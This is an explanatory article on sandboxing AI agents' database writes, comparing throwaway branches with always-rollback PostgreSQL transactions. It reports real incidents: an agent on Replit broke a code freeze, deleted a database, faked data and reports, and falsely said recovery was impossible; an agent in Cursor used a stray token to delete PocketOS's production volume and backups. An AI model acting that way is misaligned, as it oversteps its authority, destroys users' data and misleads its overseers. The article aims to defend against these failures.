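# Sandboxing AI agents' database writes with throwaway branches and transactions that always roll back

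## Database writes, transactions and branches: the background

A database sandbox lets an AI agent change data and see the results without affecting the real data. Most organisations keep their orders, accounts and customer records in a relational database, which stores data in tables of rows and columns and is controlled with a language called SQL. An *agent* here is a language model that acts by calling tools, in this case tools that run SQL or manage databases. If the agent works directly on the *production database*, the live one that real users and services depend on, a wrong statement damages real records. Two techniques remove most of that danger. The agent can work on a *branch*, which is a disposable copy of the database, or its statements can run in an *always-rollback transaction*, where the database executes them and the surrounding software then always undoes them.

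### How an agent changes a row

A user asks for something in plain language, and the model writes a SQL statement. A tool sends the statement to the database and returns the result, which may be rows, a count of changed rows or an error message. The model reads the result and writes the next statement. The tool often belongs to a *tool server*, a program that offers tools to agents, commonly over a standard named the Model Context Protocol.

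This usually takes many rounds. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at 22 data tasks and counted an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt. Only 1.26 of those were attempts at the whole query. Nearly all the rest looked through tables and columns or tried out fragments. The tasks involved finding and combining data, so a bad guess wasted a little time, but an agent that writes to a database by the same trial and error leaves its bad guesses in the tables.

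Most writes to rows use one of three SQL statements: INSERT adds rows, UPDATE changes values in existing rows, and DELETE removes rows. A *schema change* alters the database's structure, for example by adding a column, dropping a table or building an index (a lookup structure that speeds up searches). UPDATE and DELETE normally include a WHERE clause, which selects the rows they apply to. Without one, they apply to every row in the table.

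Take an online shop with an orders table of 10,000 rows. Forty of them are test orders that developers placed while trying out the checkout, and somebody asks an agent to mark those forty as refunded. The right statement would be:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE is_test = true;
```

The agent omits the filter:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded';
```

This is perfectly valid SQL. It produces no error, and it changes all 10,000 rows, 9,960 of which are real orders.

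### Transactions, row versions and the log

A database can treat several statements as one unit, a *transaction*, and either apply them all (*commit*) or discard them all (*rollback*). The standard example is a bank payment, used in the *Transactions* chapter of the manual for PostgreSQL, the open-source database behind most of the cases in later sections. Moving $100 from Alice to Bob takes four updates, and a crash after the second must not leave the money taken from Alice but not given to Bob. The updates are invisible to other sessions (connections to the database) until the commit, when all four become visible at once.

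A transaction can also include a *savepoint*, a marker that lets a later command undo only the work done after it. Suppose the bank debits Alice and then credits Bob when it should have credited Wally. If it set a savepoint between the two steps, it can undo the credit to Bob while keeping the debit, then credit Wally and commit.

A transaction of several statements starts with the command BEGIN. Without it, PostgreSQL works in autocommit mode, where each statement is its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds, according to the PostgreSQL manual page *BEGIN*. An agent's write is then committed before anyone can check the result.

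PostgreSQL can roll back changes because it does not overwrite rows. An update writes a new version of the row and leaves the old one in place. The PostgreSQL developer Robert Haas explains in *mvcc and vacuum* (2017) that PostgreSQL adds the new version to the table in basically the same way as a newly inserted row, and that other database systems handle updates differently. PostgreSQL stores each version with the number of the transaction that created it. In a demonstration by Egor Rogov on Postgres Professional's website, transaction 3664 inserts a row, and the stored version includes that number.

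Queries read from a snapshot. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains that, under the default settings, a query sees what other transactions had committed when the query began, plus any changes its own transaction has made so far. While a transaction is open, its own session therefore reads the new values, while other sessions still read the old ones. If the transaction rolls back, its row versions never become visible to other sessions, but they take up space in the table until a cleanup process called *vacuum* frees it.

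PostgreSQL also keeps a *write-ahead log*, an ordered record of every change. The central rule, according to Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, is that a change may go into the data files only after the log record describing it has reached permanent storage. After a crash, the database can use the log to redo any changes missing from the data files. More important here, an administrator can also restore an older backup and replay the log up to a chosen moment to recover the database as it stood then.

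### The same mistake in three places

On the live database, the tool sends the agent's statement without a BEGIN, so PostgreSQL changes 10,000 rows, commits, and returns the count. The model may well detect that the count should have been 40, but by then any customer who looks up an order finds it marked as refunded. ROLLBACK can't undo the change because no transaction is open. A second UPDATE can't repair the damage either, because the first one overwrote the record of which orders had been paid, shipped or cancelled. The old row versions may survive in the table's files for a while, but ordinary queries no longer reach them. The shop has to recover the statuses from the backup and the log, if it has kept them. Replaying the log to the second before the mistake restores the right statuses, but the restored database lacks every order placed since, so somebody has to reconcile it with the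 live one.

In an always-rollback transaction, the software around the agent sends BEGIN before the agent's statement runs. The database then reports that the statement changed 10,000 rows. If the agent queries the table, it finds every order marked as refunded, while the shop's website, in its own session, still reads the old statuses. The software then sends ROLLBACK, whatever the agent has concluded. The agent adds the filter and tries again in a new transaction. This time the statement changes 40 rows, and the software rolls that back too.

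At this point the forty test orders are still not refunded. An always-rollback transaction can only rehearse a write, and somebody, or some other piece of software, must afterwards run the approved statement for real, on data that may have changed in the meantime. The rehearsal also takes place on the live database. Another session that wants to update one of the 10,000 rows has to wait until the agent's transaction ends, so a slow agent can hold up real customers. (A rollback also leaves certain things behind, which the section on PostgreSQL takes up.)

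With a branch, the whole experiment runs outside the original database. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated database state that derives from a parent state, that its users can change independently, and that shares as much unchanged data with the parent as possible. This sharing saves time and disk space. A full *clone*, a separate running copy of the database, can take a long time to create and double the disk space used if the system copies every byte. With *copy-on-write*, parent and branch start with the same stored data, and the system copies a piece only when one of them changes it. Systems differ in what counts as a piece and where they do the copying, which the section on Neon and storage clones covers.

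The shop's agent connects to a branch of the production database and runs its statement there. The statement commits, and the branch now holds 10,000 refunded orders. The branch has its own copy of the storage that the update changed and still shares the customers, products and invoices with its parent. Production is unchanged, and no customer's update has to wait. The agent can discard the branch, create a new one and try again with the filter. Once the count is right, the shop still has to apply the change to production, either by running the statement again there or by a *merge*, which combines the changes on the branch with those made meanwhile on the parent. Orders that customers placed after the branch began exist only in production.

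Ang and colleagues give several reasons not to use transactions for everything, even though every major relational database already has them. A transaction is meant to be short, and one that stays open for hours forces the database to keep old row versions that vacuum would otherwise remove. It also has no name and ends with its session, so nobody can leave it overnight and come back to it. With savepoints, an agent can try one alternative, back out and try the next, but it cannot keep two alternatives side by side and compare them. The visibility rule above creates a further limit. If an agent adds a column in an open transaction and then starts the shop's own software to test it, that software connects in a different session and does not see the column, whereas it would if the agent had made the change on a branch.

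This matters little for a job like refunding forty orders, where a transaction is the lighter tool. The case for branches gets stronger as agents try more alternatives, and they seem to try many. Liu and colleagues observed that at Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases with branches, agents created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than humans. They don't give the underlying counts, so the ratios show little beyond the direction of the difference.

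### Why not give the agent read-only access?

A read-only connection prevents accidental writes, and for many agents it is the right choice. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that today's data agents mostly just find data, summarise it and return an answer, so a mistake produces a wrong answer. In their example of a tax agent that also reconciles accounts and files returns, a mistake can overwrite records and submit legally binding documents.

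Some tasks, though, require changing the database. A *migration* moves a database from one structure to another. A *correction* repairs wrong values, as with the test orders. A *backfill* computes values for existing rows when a new column or rule needs them. A read-only agent can draft the SQL for any of these and leave a person to run it, but then the SQL runs for real for the first time in production. Querying the data first catches only some mistakes. The agent could count the test orders, get 40, and still leave the filter out of the UPDATE it writes next.

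Ang, Durand and colleagues describe a task where reading would help even less. An agent has to add loyalty tiers to a shop's customer table. It adds the tier column in one branch, then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the tiers from each customer's payment history. Test queries show that nearly all customers are in the lowest tier, because the thresholds were poor. The agent goes back to the first branch, which has the column but no values, creates a third branch from it and fills in the tiers using new thresholds. This time the tests pass, and the third branch goes into the main database. The agent had to write the tiers and run the application's tests against them to find out that the problem was in the thresholds rather than the SQL.

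### Rolled-back tests and sandbox consoles

Programmers were discarding test writes long before language models could write SQL. Automated tests of a web application have to write to a database, and each test should start from the same data. Frameworks such as Ruby on Rails and Django can therefore run each test inside a transaction and roll it back afterwards, which is much faster than rebuilding the database every time. One known limitation is that code waiting for a commit does not run normally in these tests, because the transaction never commits. Django has a separate test class that does commit, for testing such code.

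Rails extended the idea from tests to its console, a command line where a developer can run the application's code against its database. The source code in the Ruby on Rails documentation shows that, with the sandbox option, the console starts by printing a message that it will roll back any modifications on exit. The same message already appears under version 2.1.0, from 2008, in O'Reilly's *Working with Rails from the Console*. An engineer at the clothing reseller thredUP checked the logs and reported in thredUP's *A less permanent rails console* that the sandbox wraps the entire session in one transaction, with a savepoint around each write.

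People did use Rails sandbox mode on live data. Salsify's *a safer rails console* quotes the common advice to get into the habit of using it for every production console. Warnings about its limits are about as old as that advice. Schöler (2014), in *Your Rails sandbox console*, recommends the feature but warns that it cannot restore deleted files or recall sent emails. Oinak, in *Safer sandboxing in Rails*, adds payments, file uploads and calls to outside services to the list. Unlike a developer at a console, an agent that writes a dozen statements per task, against tables it has only just seen, may not know which commands send email.

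The orders table illustrates three questions about any such sandbox. The first is *fidelity*, or how well an outcome in the sandbox predicts the outcome in production. The filter may pick out 40 orders on this morning's branch and 43 in production this afternoon, or the update may take a second on a quiet copy but block the checkout on a busy server. The second is *leakage*, which is any effect or data that leaves the sandbox when it was meant to stay inside. If the shop's software pays the customer back for each refunded order, a rehearsal that triggers that software sends out real money. A branch with 10,000 real orders also exposes real names and addresses to the agent. The third is *cleanup*, which covers what remains after the agent has finished, who has to remove it, and whether removing it actually erases it.

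## The Replit deletion of July 2025 and the separation of test and production data

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, whose app it was building. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. The agent belonged to Replit, a service where people describe an app in ordinary language and an agent writes it, tests it and puts it online. Lemkin posted about the project on X as it went along, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there, so both sides have given public accounts.

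### What Lemkin lost and how he got it back

Lemkin was delighted at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his July 17 post, in which he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and reported $607.70 in extra charges over three and a half days. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

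He had by then declared a "code and action freeze", but on Replit this was only an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, a post for the database-tool vendor Bytebase, quotes the line in the project's instruction file: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr later wrote that Replit's architecture made a real freeze impossible.

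During the freeze the agent ran `npm run db:push`, according to the screenshots in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. In JavaScript projects a script with that name usually compares the table definitions in the app's code with the database, then alters the database to match, which can include dropping tables. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

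The deletion is well established because Replit confirmed it. In a July 20 post reproduced by NDTV, Masad acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable. The details are much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* takes the record counts from the agent's own messages, which are also the source for the command and for the explanation that the agent "panicked" when it saw an empty database. A language model asked to explain a failure will write something plausible whether or not it is true. This explanation is also a bit odd, because if the database already looked empty before the command ran, either the agent's queries were wrong or something else had emptied it earlier. Masad promised a refund and a postmortem, and a log of the commands would settle the order of events.

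The term "production" needs qualification too. SaaStr described the records as live business data, but heise online reports that Lemkin himself called the project a demo app containing real data and put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. On July 19 Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. (The "rollback" here is a Replit feature that restores an earlier state of an app, not the SQL command.)

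Replit had launched this version of the feature two months earlier. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, explains how it worked. Neon kept a history of every change to the data, typically for up to seven days. When a user wanted to preview an old checkpoint, Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database as it stood at that checkpoint, connected a temporary server to it and loaded the matching version of the code. If the user chose to restore the checkpoint permanently, the branch replaced the current database.

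The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr attributes the false answer to the agent not having access to Replit's documentation. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the agent answered so confidently. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that next time he would challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

### Two databases in place of one

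The agent could reach the live records because Replit used one database for both development and the published app. SaaStr conceded that its team never imagined this. A rollback therefore could not undo the experiments without also rewinding the live data.

Replit had already announced separate development and production databases in the post that Soto linked to in May, which also introduced App History, but Lemkin's app still did not have them in July. After the deletion, Masad said that an automatic rollout had begun. Replit released the feature in beta for new apps, then extended it to existing ones.

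Under the old system, forking an app to experiment on a copy also put the original's data at risk. The fork received the original's database address along with its code, so both apps wrote to the same tables. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss. A fork, which Replit now calls a remix, gets a new development database with its own copy of the data.

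Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current design. The agent can freely change the development database but can only read production, through a *read replica*, a continuously updated copy that accepts no writes. App code finds its database through the `DATABASE_URL` setting, which holds the development address in the agent's sessions and the production address in the published app. The same `npm run db:push` would now run against the development database.

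A change to the structure of the database reaches production in five steps:

1. The agent adds, alters or drops tables and columns in the development database, as often as it likes.
2. When the user publishes the app, Replit compares the structures of the two databases and generates the SQL that would bring production into line. Thom, in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, describes this as a deterministic process, built on an existing tool named drizzle-kit.
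3. Replit runs that SQL on a temporary branch of production and flags changes that could remove data.
4. The user can open a preview of the new app, which runs on the migrated copy.
5. Once the user approves, Replit applies the changes to production, sometimes stopping the app briefly.

The third step does the most to make the test match production. A development database usually holds a few dummy records. If the agent adds a rule that no two customers may share an email address, the rule works there but fails on production, where two customers already share one. The branch contains the real rows, so the rule fails on the branch instead. However, publishing doesn't transfer triggers, functions or access grants, so a trigger that the agent created and tested in development will be missing in production.

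Replit's tools for copying and restoring each cover a different part of the app:

| Operation | Code | Development database | Production database |
| - | - | - | - |
| Roll back to a checkpoint | Returns to the checkpoint | Returns to the checkpoint | No change |
| Preview before publishing | Runs the new version | No change | No change; Replit migrates a temporary copy |
| Publish | New version goes live | No change | Structure changes; existing rows stay unless a change drops or converts them |
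| Restore production to a point in time | No change | No change | Returns to the chosen second |

Replit keeps seven days of production history by default. Restoring the database to an earlier point replaces the live data, including records added since then, and the user cannot return to the later version.

When a user publishes an app, Replit normally carries over only the database's structure from development to production, not the rows. This design works well for building software but is rather useless for a job like refunding forty test orders. The agent can correct the rows in development, but the user still has to edit the production rows by hand or find another way to change them.

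### Would a branch or a rolled-back transaction have helped?

If the agent had had only the address of a branch, its command would have emptied the branch and left the records of 1,206 executives in the original database. SaaStr claims that Replit's separate development and production databases would also have protected the records, but that depends on where the records were. Replit creates a production database when the user publishes. If the agent had gathered the records while building a demo, they could easily have been in the development database, which the agent can still wipe. The remedy would then have been to restore a checkpoint, as Lemkin did.

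An always-rollback transaction would probably not have prevented the deletion. If Replit had given the agent a SQL tool that rolled back every transaction, `npm run db:push` would still have bypassed it, because that shell command starts another program that reads the database address, opens its own connection and commits its own changes. To catch those changes, the rollback mechanism would have to sit between the database and every program the agent can start. Even then, it would suit a nine-day building project badly, because the project needs to keep changes to its database.

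Neither technique would have enforced the freeze on code changes. Lemkin tried again on July 20 and reported that the agent broke the freeze within seconds. The techniques also would not have prevented the fake reports or the false statement about recovery, though that statement matters much less when the original data is intact elsewhere. The Register also describes a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent created. A branch could have kept those records out of production, but only if somebody noticed before merging that they were invented.

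All of this assumes that the database address leads to the sandbox. Prisma, which makes database tools for JavaScript programmers, describes how it can lead to production instead. Its older software plans schema changes using a scratch database, called a *shadow database*. The software wipes this database at the start of each run without asking, so if somebody enters the production address in the shadow database setting, it wipes production. Prisma reports that in late July 2026 a developer found every production table empty ten minutes into an agent session. In another case Prisma cites, an agent that had been asked to change one field dropped 87 tables because the project's settings file pointed at production. Prisma uses these cases to promote a new version that needs no shadow database, but the mechanism is simple and Prisma had long warned about it in its documentation.

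### PocketOS: an agent in staging deletes production

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

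Unlike Lemkin, PocketOS had a separate environment for tests. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes Crane as saying that the agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a rehearsal version of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. To fix this, it decided to delete a *volume*, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway. It found an API token, a long password used by programs, and sent the deletion request with it, though the token had been created for something else. Crane says all of this took nine seconds.

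*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms the central facts: the agent found the token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete` on a production volume. Users can limit a Railway token to one project, or to one environment within it, but this token covered everything in the account. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately.

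Neither a throwaway branch nor a rolled-back transaction could have stopped this request. The agent deleted the disk that held the database without using SQL, so there was no transaction to roll back. A branch would have helped no more than the staging environment did, because the token also gave access to the original. The same danger can arise in a branching system, because an agent that creates its own branches needs a key for the service that manages them. If that key can delete any database in the account, the agent can delete the parent too.

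Recovery from a backup and the write-ahead log works only if both survive the mistake, and here the same request could also reach the backups. Crane wrote that it deleted all the volume-level backups. Abdelwahab describes it more mildly, as a cascading delete that made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups, which suggests that the problem went beyond the display. Railway separately keeps off-site copies for disasters such as hardware failure. Particle News reports that PocketOS at first relied on a three-month-old backup and that Railway later restored the lost data from the off-site copies.

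Both companies recovered because a copy existed that the agent had not destroyed. In Lemkin's case, Neon kept the history outside the tables that the agent's command could change. PocketOS relied more on luck, because its own recent backups were gone, or appeared to be. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway's first messages indicated that it could not recover the data.

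The reasons for the agent's behaviour remain uncertain. The Verge advised caution about some details because they came from the chatbot itself. Railway could see the request and the token that authorised it, but server records don't show why an agent sent a request, so Abdelwahab's statement that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step is an interpretation. Railway also has an interest in calling the endpoint "legacy", though its admission that the API deleted volumes without any delay is easier to believe because it counts against the company.

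Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. It also recommends its own tool server, which uses short-lived tokens and has the user choose which projects an agent may access. The server's fixed list of tools limits what an agent can do through that server, but an agent that can also run shell commands may still find an old token on the disk and call the API directly, as this one did. Abdelwahab's claim that the list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

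Replit's redesign has a similar limit, because its ban on agent writes covers only the production database that Replit manages. Some users connect their apps to a database elsewhere and keep its address among the project's stored secrets. If the agent's programs can read that address and the connection allows writes, Replit's separation of test and production data doesn't protect that database.

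## PostgreSQL: what a rolled-back write tests and what it leaves behind

Suppose the shop has removed every stray password and address, and the agent can reach the orders table only through a tool that opens a transaction, runs the agent's SQL and rolls it back. The statements still run on the production server against the real rows, so they test some things very faithfully, but they also share that server with paying customers. The rollback discards every change to rows and tables, but it leaves gaps in the order numbers, dead row versions and sometimes a lock. Anything PostgreSQL postpones until commit never happens.

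### One rehearsal, statement by statement

This complete transaction refunds the forty test orders and always rolls back. Its total time limit requires PostgreSQL 17 or later, and comparing old and new values requires version 18.

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';
SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '10s';
SET LOCAL idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '30s';
SET LOCAL transaction_timeout = '60s';

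SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE is_test = true;

SAVEPOINT attempt;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE is_test = true
RETURNING id, old.status AS old_status, new.status AS new_status;

SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
ROLLBACK;
```

BEGIN switches off autocommit for the statements that follow. Each SET LOCAL line sets a time limit that ends with the transaction, so the next user of the connection doesn't inherit it. The first limit cancels a statement that has waited two seconds for another session's lock, and the second cancels a statement that has run for ten seconds. Exceeding either of the other two closes the connection, and PostgreSQL then rolls back the open transaction.

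The idle limit alone is not enough for an agent. The blog post *all your gucs in a row idle in transaction session timeout* (a GUC is a PostgreSQL setting) explains that the limit applies to each pause separately, so a transaction that runs one statement every four minutes never reaches a five-minute limit. Agents pause like this between queries while the model runs, so the total limit is needed to stop their long transactions. The post suggests a five-minute idle limit as a backstop for ordinary applications, but a rehearsal that may lock customers' orders should get much less, which is why the limits above are thirty and sixty seconds. PostgreSQL has no idle limit by default, and Amazon's hosted versions allow 24 hours. Any session can also disable the idle limit by setting it to zero, so it protects against software that leaves a transaction open by mistake, but not against an agent that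 chooses to remove the limit.

The SELECT gives the expected count, 40. The UPDATE then returns the changed rows and their count. If the agent has again left out the filter, the count is 10,000. The agent then sends `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT attempt`, adds the filter and reruns the statement, which now returns a count of 40. The agent can use the returned rows to check that it changed the correct orders as well as the correct number. The rows also show each order's previous status. If two of the forty were already "refunded", somebody may have started this job earlier, and the agent should find out before continuing.

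The line about constraints forces some checks that PostgreSQL would otherwise leave until the commit. The ROLLBACK then discards the forty changes. If the tool crashes before it sends that command, PostgreSQL rolls back anyway once it notices that the connection has gone. This is a real strength of the method, because keeping the changes takes an explicit COMMIT, while losing them takes nothing. (Whether the agent itself can send a COMMIT is a matter for the section on tool servers.)

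How long the transaction stays open depends mostly on how long the model thinks between queries. If it thinks for five seconds per query, the dozen or so queries that Liu and colleagues counted per attempt would take about a minute, so the agent could reach the sixty-second limit before it finished exploring. The agent should therefore explore with ordinary read queries first and open the transaction only to test a write. Better still, the tool can run the whole block above as one call, so the transaction never waits for the model between BEGIN and ROLLBACK and lasts a fraction of a second.

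### What the agent learns

A rolled-back write gives an exact row count. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command can estimate the count without running the statement, but it uses statistics from a random sample of the table, which may be out of date. The estimate also can't show that a statement will fail.

According to Teja-sudo's tool description, *mutation_dry_run*, one such rehearsal gives an agent the true row count, a sample of the rows before and after the change, and, if the statement fails, PostgreSQL's error code, the name of the violated constraint and any hint. The sample has ten rows by default and twenty at most, and it can be misleading. Developers probably placed the test orders while building the checkout, so these may well be the oldest rows in the table. If the sample is simply the first ten rows, an UPDATE without a filter could return ten test orders, all correctly refunded, but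 the row count of 10,000 would reveal the mistake.

A constraint error is often the most useful result. For example, the orders table might have a check constraint that limits the status to "paid", "shipped", "cancelled" or "returned". If the agent's UPDATE sets any other status, it fails, and PostgreSQL returns error code 23514 (check violation) with the constraint's name. The agent can then look up the constraint and correct the status. A read-only agent would have to think to look for the constraint beforehand.

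After any error, PostgreSQL rejects every further statement in the transaction until a rollback, or a rollback to a savepoint. A tool that tests a whole file of statements and continues past failures therefore has to set savepoints as it goes. Teja-sudo's *dry_run_sql_file* describes a file-testing tool that continues by default so that it can show all the errors at once. Several of those errors can come from a single mistake. If the third statement was supposed to add a column and failed, every later statement that fills the column will fail too.

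The agent also sees the work of *triggers*, which are functions that the database runs automatically when rows change. Say the shop has a trigger that puts the goods from a refunded order back into stock. It runs during the rehearsal just as it would in production. If the forty test orders had two items each, the agent can query the stock table and find 80 items that no customer ever returned, because nobody had shipped them. The status change was correct and the result is still wrong. Nothing in the text of the UPDATE would have told the agent this. (A trigger that contacts an outside service really contacts it, which the section on payments and messages covers.)

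This is better fidelity than Replit's development database offers, because the always-rollback transaction uses the production data, indexes, triggers and access rights.

### Order numbers that do not come back

The shop numbers its orders with a *sequence*, a counter in the database that supplies the next number. If the last order is number 10,000 and the agent rehearses inserting three replacement orders, they get numbers 10,001 to 10,003. The rollback removes the three rows but doesn't reset the counter, so the next real order is number 10,004. PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains that this keeps sessions from blocking one another. If a rollback could return numbers to the counter, every customer placing an order would have to wait until the agent's transaction ended.

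Gaps do no harm in most tables. Crashes also cause them, as do some inserts that conflict with an existing row. They matter where someone has promised consecutive numbers, for example on invoices, but a PostgreSQL sequence can't guarantee those anyway. An agent is more likely to have trouble because the numbers change between the rehearsal and the real run. If it notes during the rehearsal that the first replacement order is number 10,001 and writes a follow-up statement for that order, the statement will match no rows in the real run, where the order is number 10,004 or later.

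The function `setval` is much more dangerous. It moves the counter to a chosen value, other sessions see the new value immediately, and a rollback does not undo it. Suppose an agent rehearses rebuilding the orders table by deleting all the rows and resetting the counter to 1. The tool's rollback restores the 10,000 orders, but the counter stays at 1. The next customer's order gets number 2, which already exists, so the insert fails. Each attempt advances the counter by only one, so the following 9,998 attempts also fail, and the shop can't take new orders until the counter passes 10,000.

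A simple defence is to grant the agent's account the USAGE right on the sequence but not UPDATE. Either right lets the account draw the next number when it inserts an order, but only UPDATE lets it reset the counter with `setval`.

### Dead rows and log records

Rollback in PostgreSQL is fast because it records that the transaction failed instead of repairing each row. Other sessions then ignore the row versions that transaction wrote. According to PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming*, a transaction's outcome takes two bits to store. Rolling back 10,000 updated rows is therefore about as fast as rolling back one, but the 10,000 new versions are still in the table's files.

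The rehearsal above, with its failed first attempt, leaves 10,040 dead versions, 10,000 from the attempt without the filter and 40 from the corrected one. Rolling back to the savepoint doesn't remove them either. A committed update also leaves dead versions, but they are the old versions of the rows instead of the new ones, so a rehearsal followed by the real run of the same update leaves roughly twice as many dead versions as the real run alone.

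The effect on this table is small. Under PostgreSQL's default settings, automatic vacuuming starts once the number of dead row versions exceeds 50 plus a fifth of the table's rows, which is 2,050 here. It would normally process the orders table within a minute or so, marking the space as free for new rows but usually leaving the file at its larger size. If a row takes 200 bytes, the table grows from about 2 MB to about 4 MB and stays there, and later rehearsals can reuse the free half.

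The write-ahead log grows as well, since PostgreSQL writes log records before the transaction commits or rolls back. At 200 bytes per row, 10,000 updates add an estimated 2 MB at least, and often more, because PostgreSQL logs a full copy of each 8 kB page the first time it changes after a checkpoint. The shop's standby servers and log archive receive all of it. The agent can measure the actual amount by putting `EXPLAIN (ANALYZE, WAL)` in front of its UPDATE, which runs the statement and reports how much log it produced.

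The same rehearsal on a table of 100 million such rows writes 20 GB of row versions and at least as much log, even though the change is rolled back. If the disk fills up, production stops. To shrink the table afterwards, an administrator has traditionally needed VACUUM FULL, which blocks even reads while it rewrites the table. TecAdmin's *PostgreSQL 19 Released* describes a new command, REPACK, that can do this while reads and writes continue, though somebody still has to notice that the table needs shrinking. In TecAdmin's test, REPACK reduced a table from 7,504 kB to 3,144 kB after half its rows had been deleted.

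### Locks, and the customers who wait for them

An UPDATE normally locks each row it changes until the transaction ends. Other sessions can still read the row, but PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* warns that, unless there is a deadlock, a session trying to change it will wait indefinitely. The manual therefore advises against keeping transactions open while an application waits for user input. The same problem arises when a transaction stays open while the application waits for a language model.

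How much of the shop stops depends on what the agent rehearses:

| Statement in the rehearsal | Viewing an order | Placing a new order | Changing an existing order |
| - | - | - | - |
| UPDATE of the forty test orders | Continues | Continues | Waits only for those forty |
| UPDATE without the filter | Continues | Continues | Waits |
| CREATE INDEX on the orders table | Continues | Waits | Waits |
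| ALTER TABLE that adds a column | Waits | Waits | Waits |

Whether a rehearsal blocks customers also depends on the kind of row lock it takes. When the shop records a payment, PostgreSQL takes a light lock on the order that the payment refers to. That lock is compatible with an UPDATE of the order's status, so payments continue during the refund rehearsal. It isn't compatible with a DELETE, so if the agent rehearses deleting orders, a customer who tries to pay for one of them has to wait.

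Savepoints help here because when a transaction rolls back to one, PostgreSQL immediately releases the locks taken since. In the rehearsal above, the agent's mistake locks all 10,000 orders, but only until the agent rolls back to the savepoint. The corrected attempt locks only forty rows, none of which matter to customers. Without the savepoint, the other 9,960 orders, which are real, would have stayed locked until the transaction ended.

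Schema changes are far worse, and they can block other queries before they even start. Adding a column requires exclusive use of the table. If a slow report is reading the orders, the ALTER TABLE queues behind it, and every new query on the table queues behind the ALTER TABLE. *all your gucs in a row idle in transaction session timeout* describes the classic outage, in which a session runs one SELECT in a transaction and then sits idle, a migration queues behind it, and the application goes down while almost nothing is running. An agent can be the session running the ALTER TABLE or the one sitting idle. In the first case, the two-second lock limit makes the ALTER TABLE time out, and the queue clears. The idle and total limits cover the second case.

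A rehearsal can even make a customer's purchase fail. Suppose the agent updates an order and then its stock record, while the checkout updates the same stock record and then the order. Each now holds a lock that the other needs. PostgreSQL detects this deadlock and aborts one of the transactions, and according to the manual, nobody should rely on which one. If it aborts the checkout, and the application doesn't retry as a well-written one would, the customer gets an error because of a write that was never going to be kept.

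A rollback releases ordinary locks but may not release *advisory locks*, whose meaning the application defines. The shop's nightly refund job, for instance, might take advisory lock 42 so that two copies of it never run together. A session-level advisory lock belongs to the connection, and PostgreSQL keeps it through a rollback until the session releases it or ends. If the agent copies the job's code into its rehearsal, its session will still hold lock 42 after the rollback. Tool servers often keep connections open and reuse them, so an apparently idle session may still hold the lock when the nightly job tries to take it hours later.

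The locks also stack, so an agent that takes lock 42 three times must release it three times. An agent can also take more locks than it intended. A query that requests a lock for each of the first 100 matching rows can lock more than 100, because PostgreSQL may call the locking function before it applies the limit. The tool can release any remaining locks by closing the connection after every rehearsal or by calling `pg_advisory_unlock_all()` after it rolls back. An agent writing new code can use transaction-level locks instead, which end with the transaction.

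### Why one open transaction holds up vacuum everywhere

Vacuum can remove an old row version only when no open transaction could still need it. PostgreSQL decides this using a cut-off based on the oldest transactions still running in the database, whichever tables those transactions have used, and keeps every row version replaced or deleted after that point. An agent that writes one row and then pauses with its transaction open therefore delays cleanup even in tables it has never read.

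Suppose the shop also has a table of shopping baskets, which customers change 100 times a second. Each change leaves a dead version. If the agent keeps its transaction open for an hour, 360,000 dead versions pile up in the basket table, and vacuum can't remove any of them, however often it runs. They take up space and, according to Postgres Pro's training material, slow down the search for current versions. With the sixty-second limit, only 6,000 pile up, which is too few to be a concern.

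Under the default settings, an idle transaction that has only read does not stop vacuum, because it holds no snapshot between statements, though it keeps its table locks. This exemption ends with the transaction's first write, so it is not much use in a sandbox meant to let the agent write.

### What the rehearsal cannot test

PostgreSQL checks most constraints at the end of each statement, but it checks *deferred* constraints when the transaction commits. Designers defer a constraint when a change has to break it briefly, for example when two tables refer to each other and one row has to exist before the other. A transaction that always rolls back never commits, so PostgreSQL never checks its deferred constraints.

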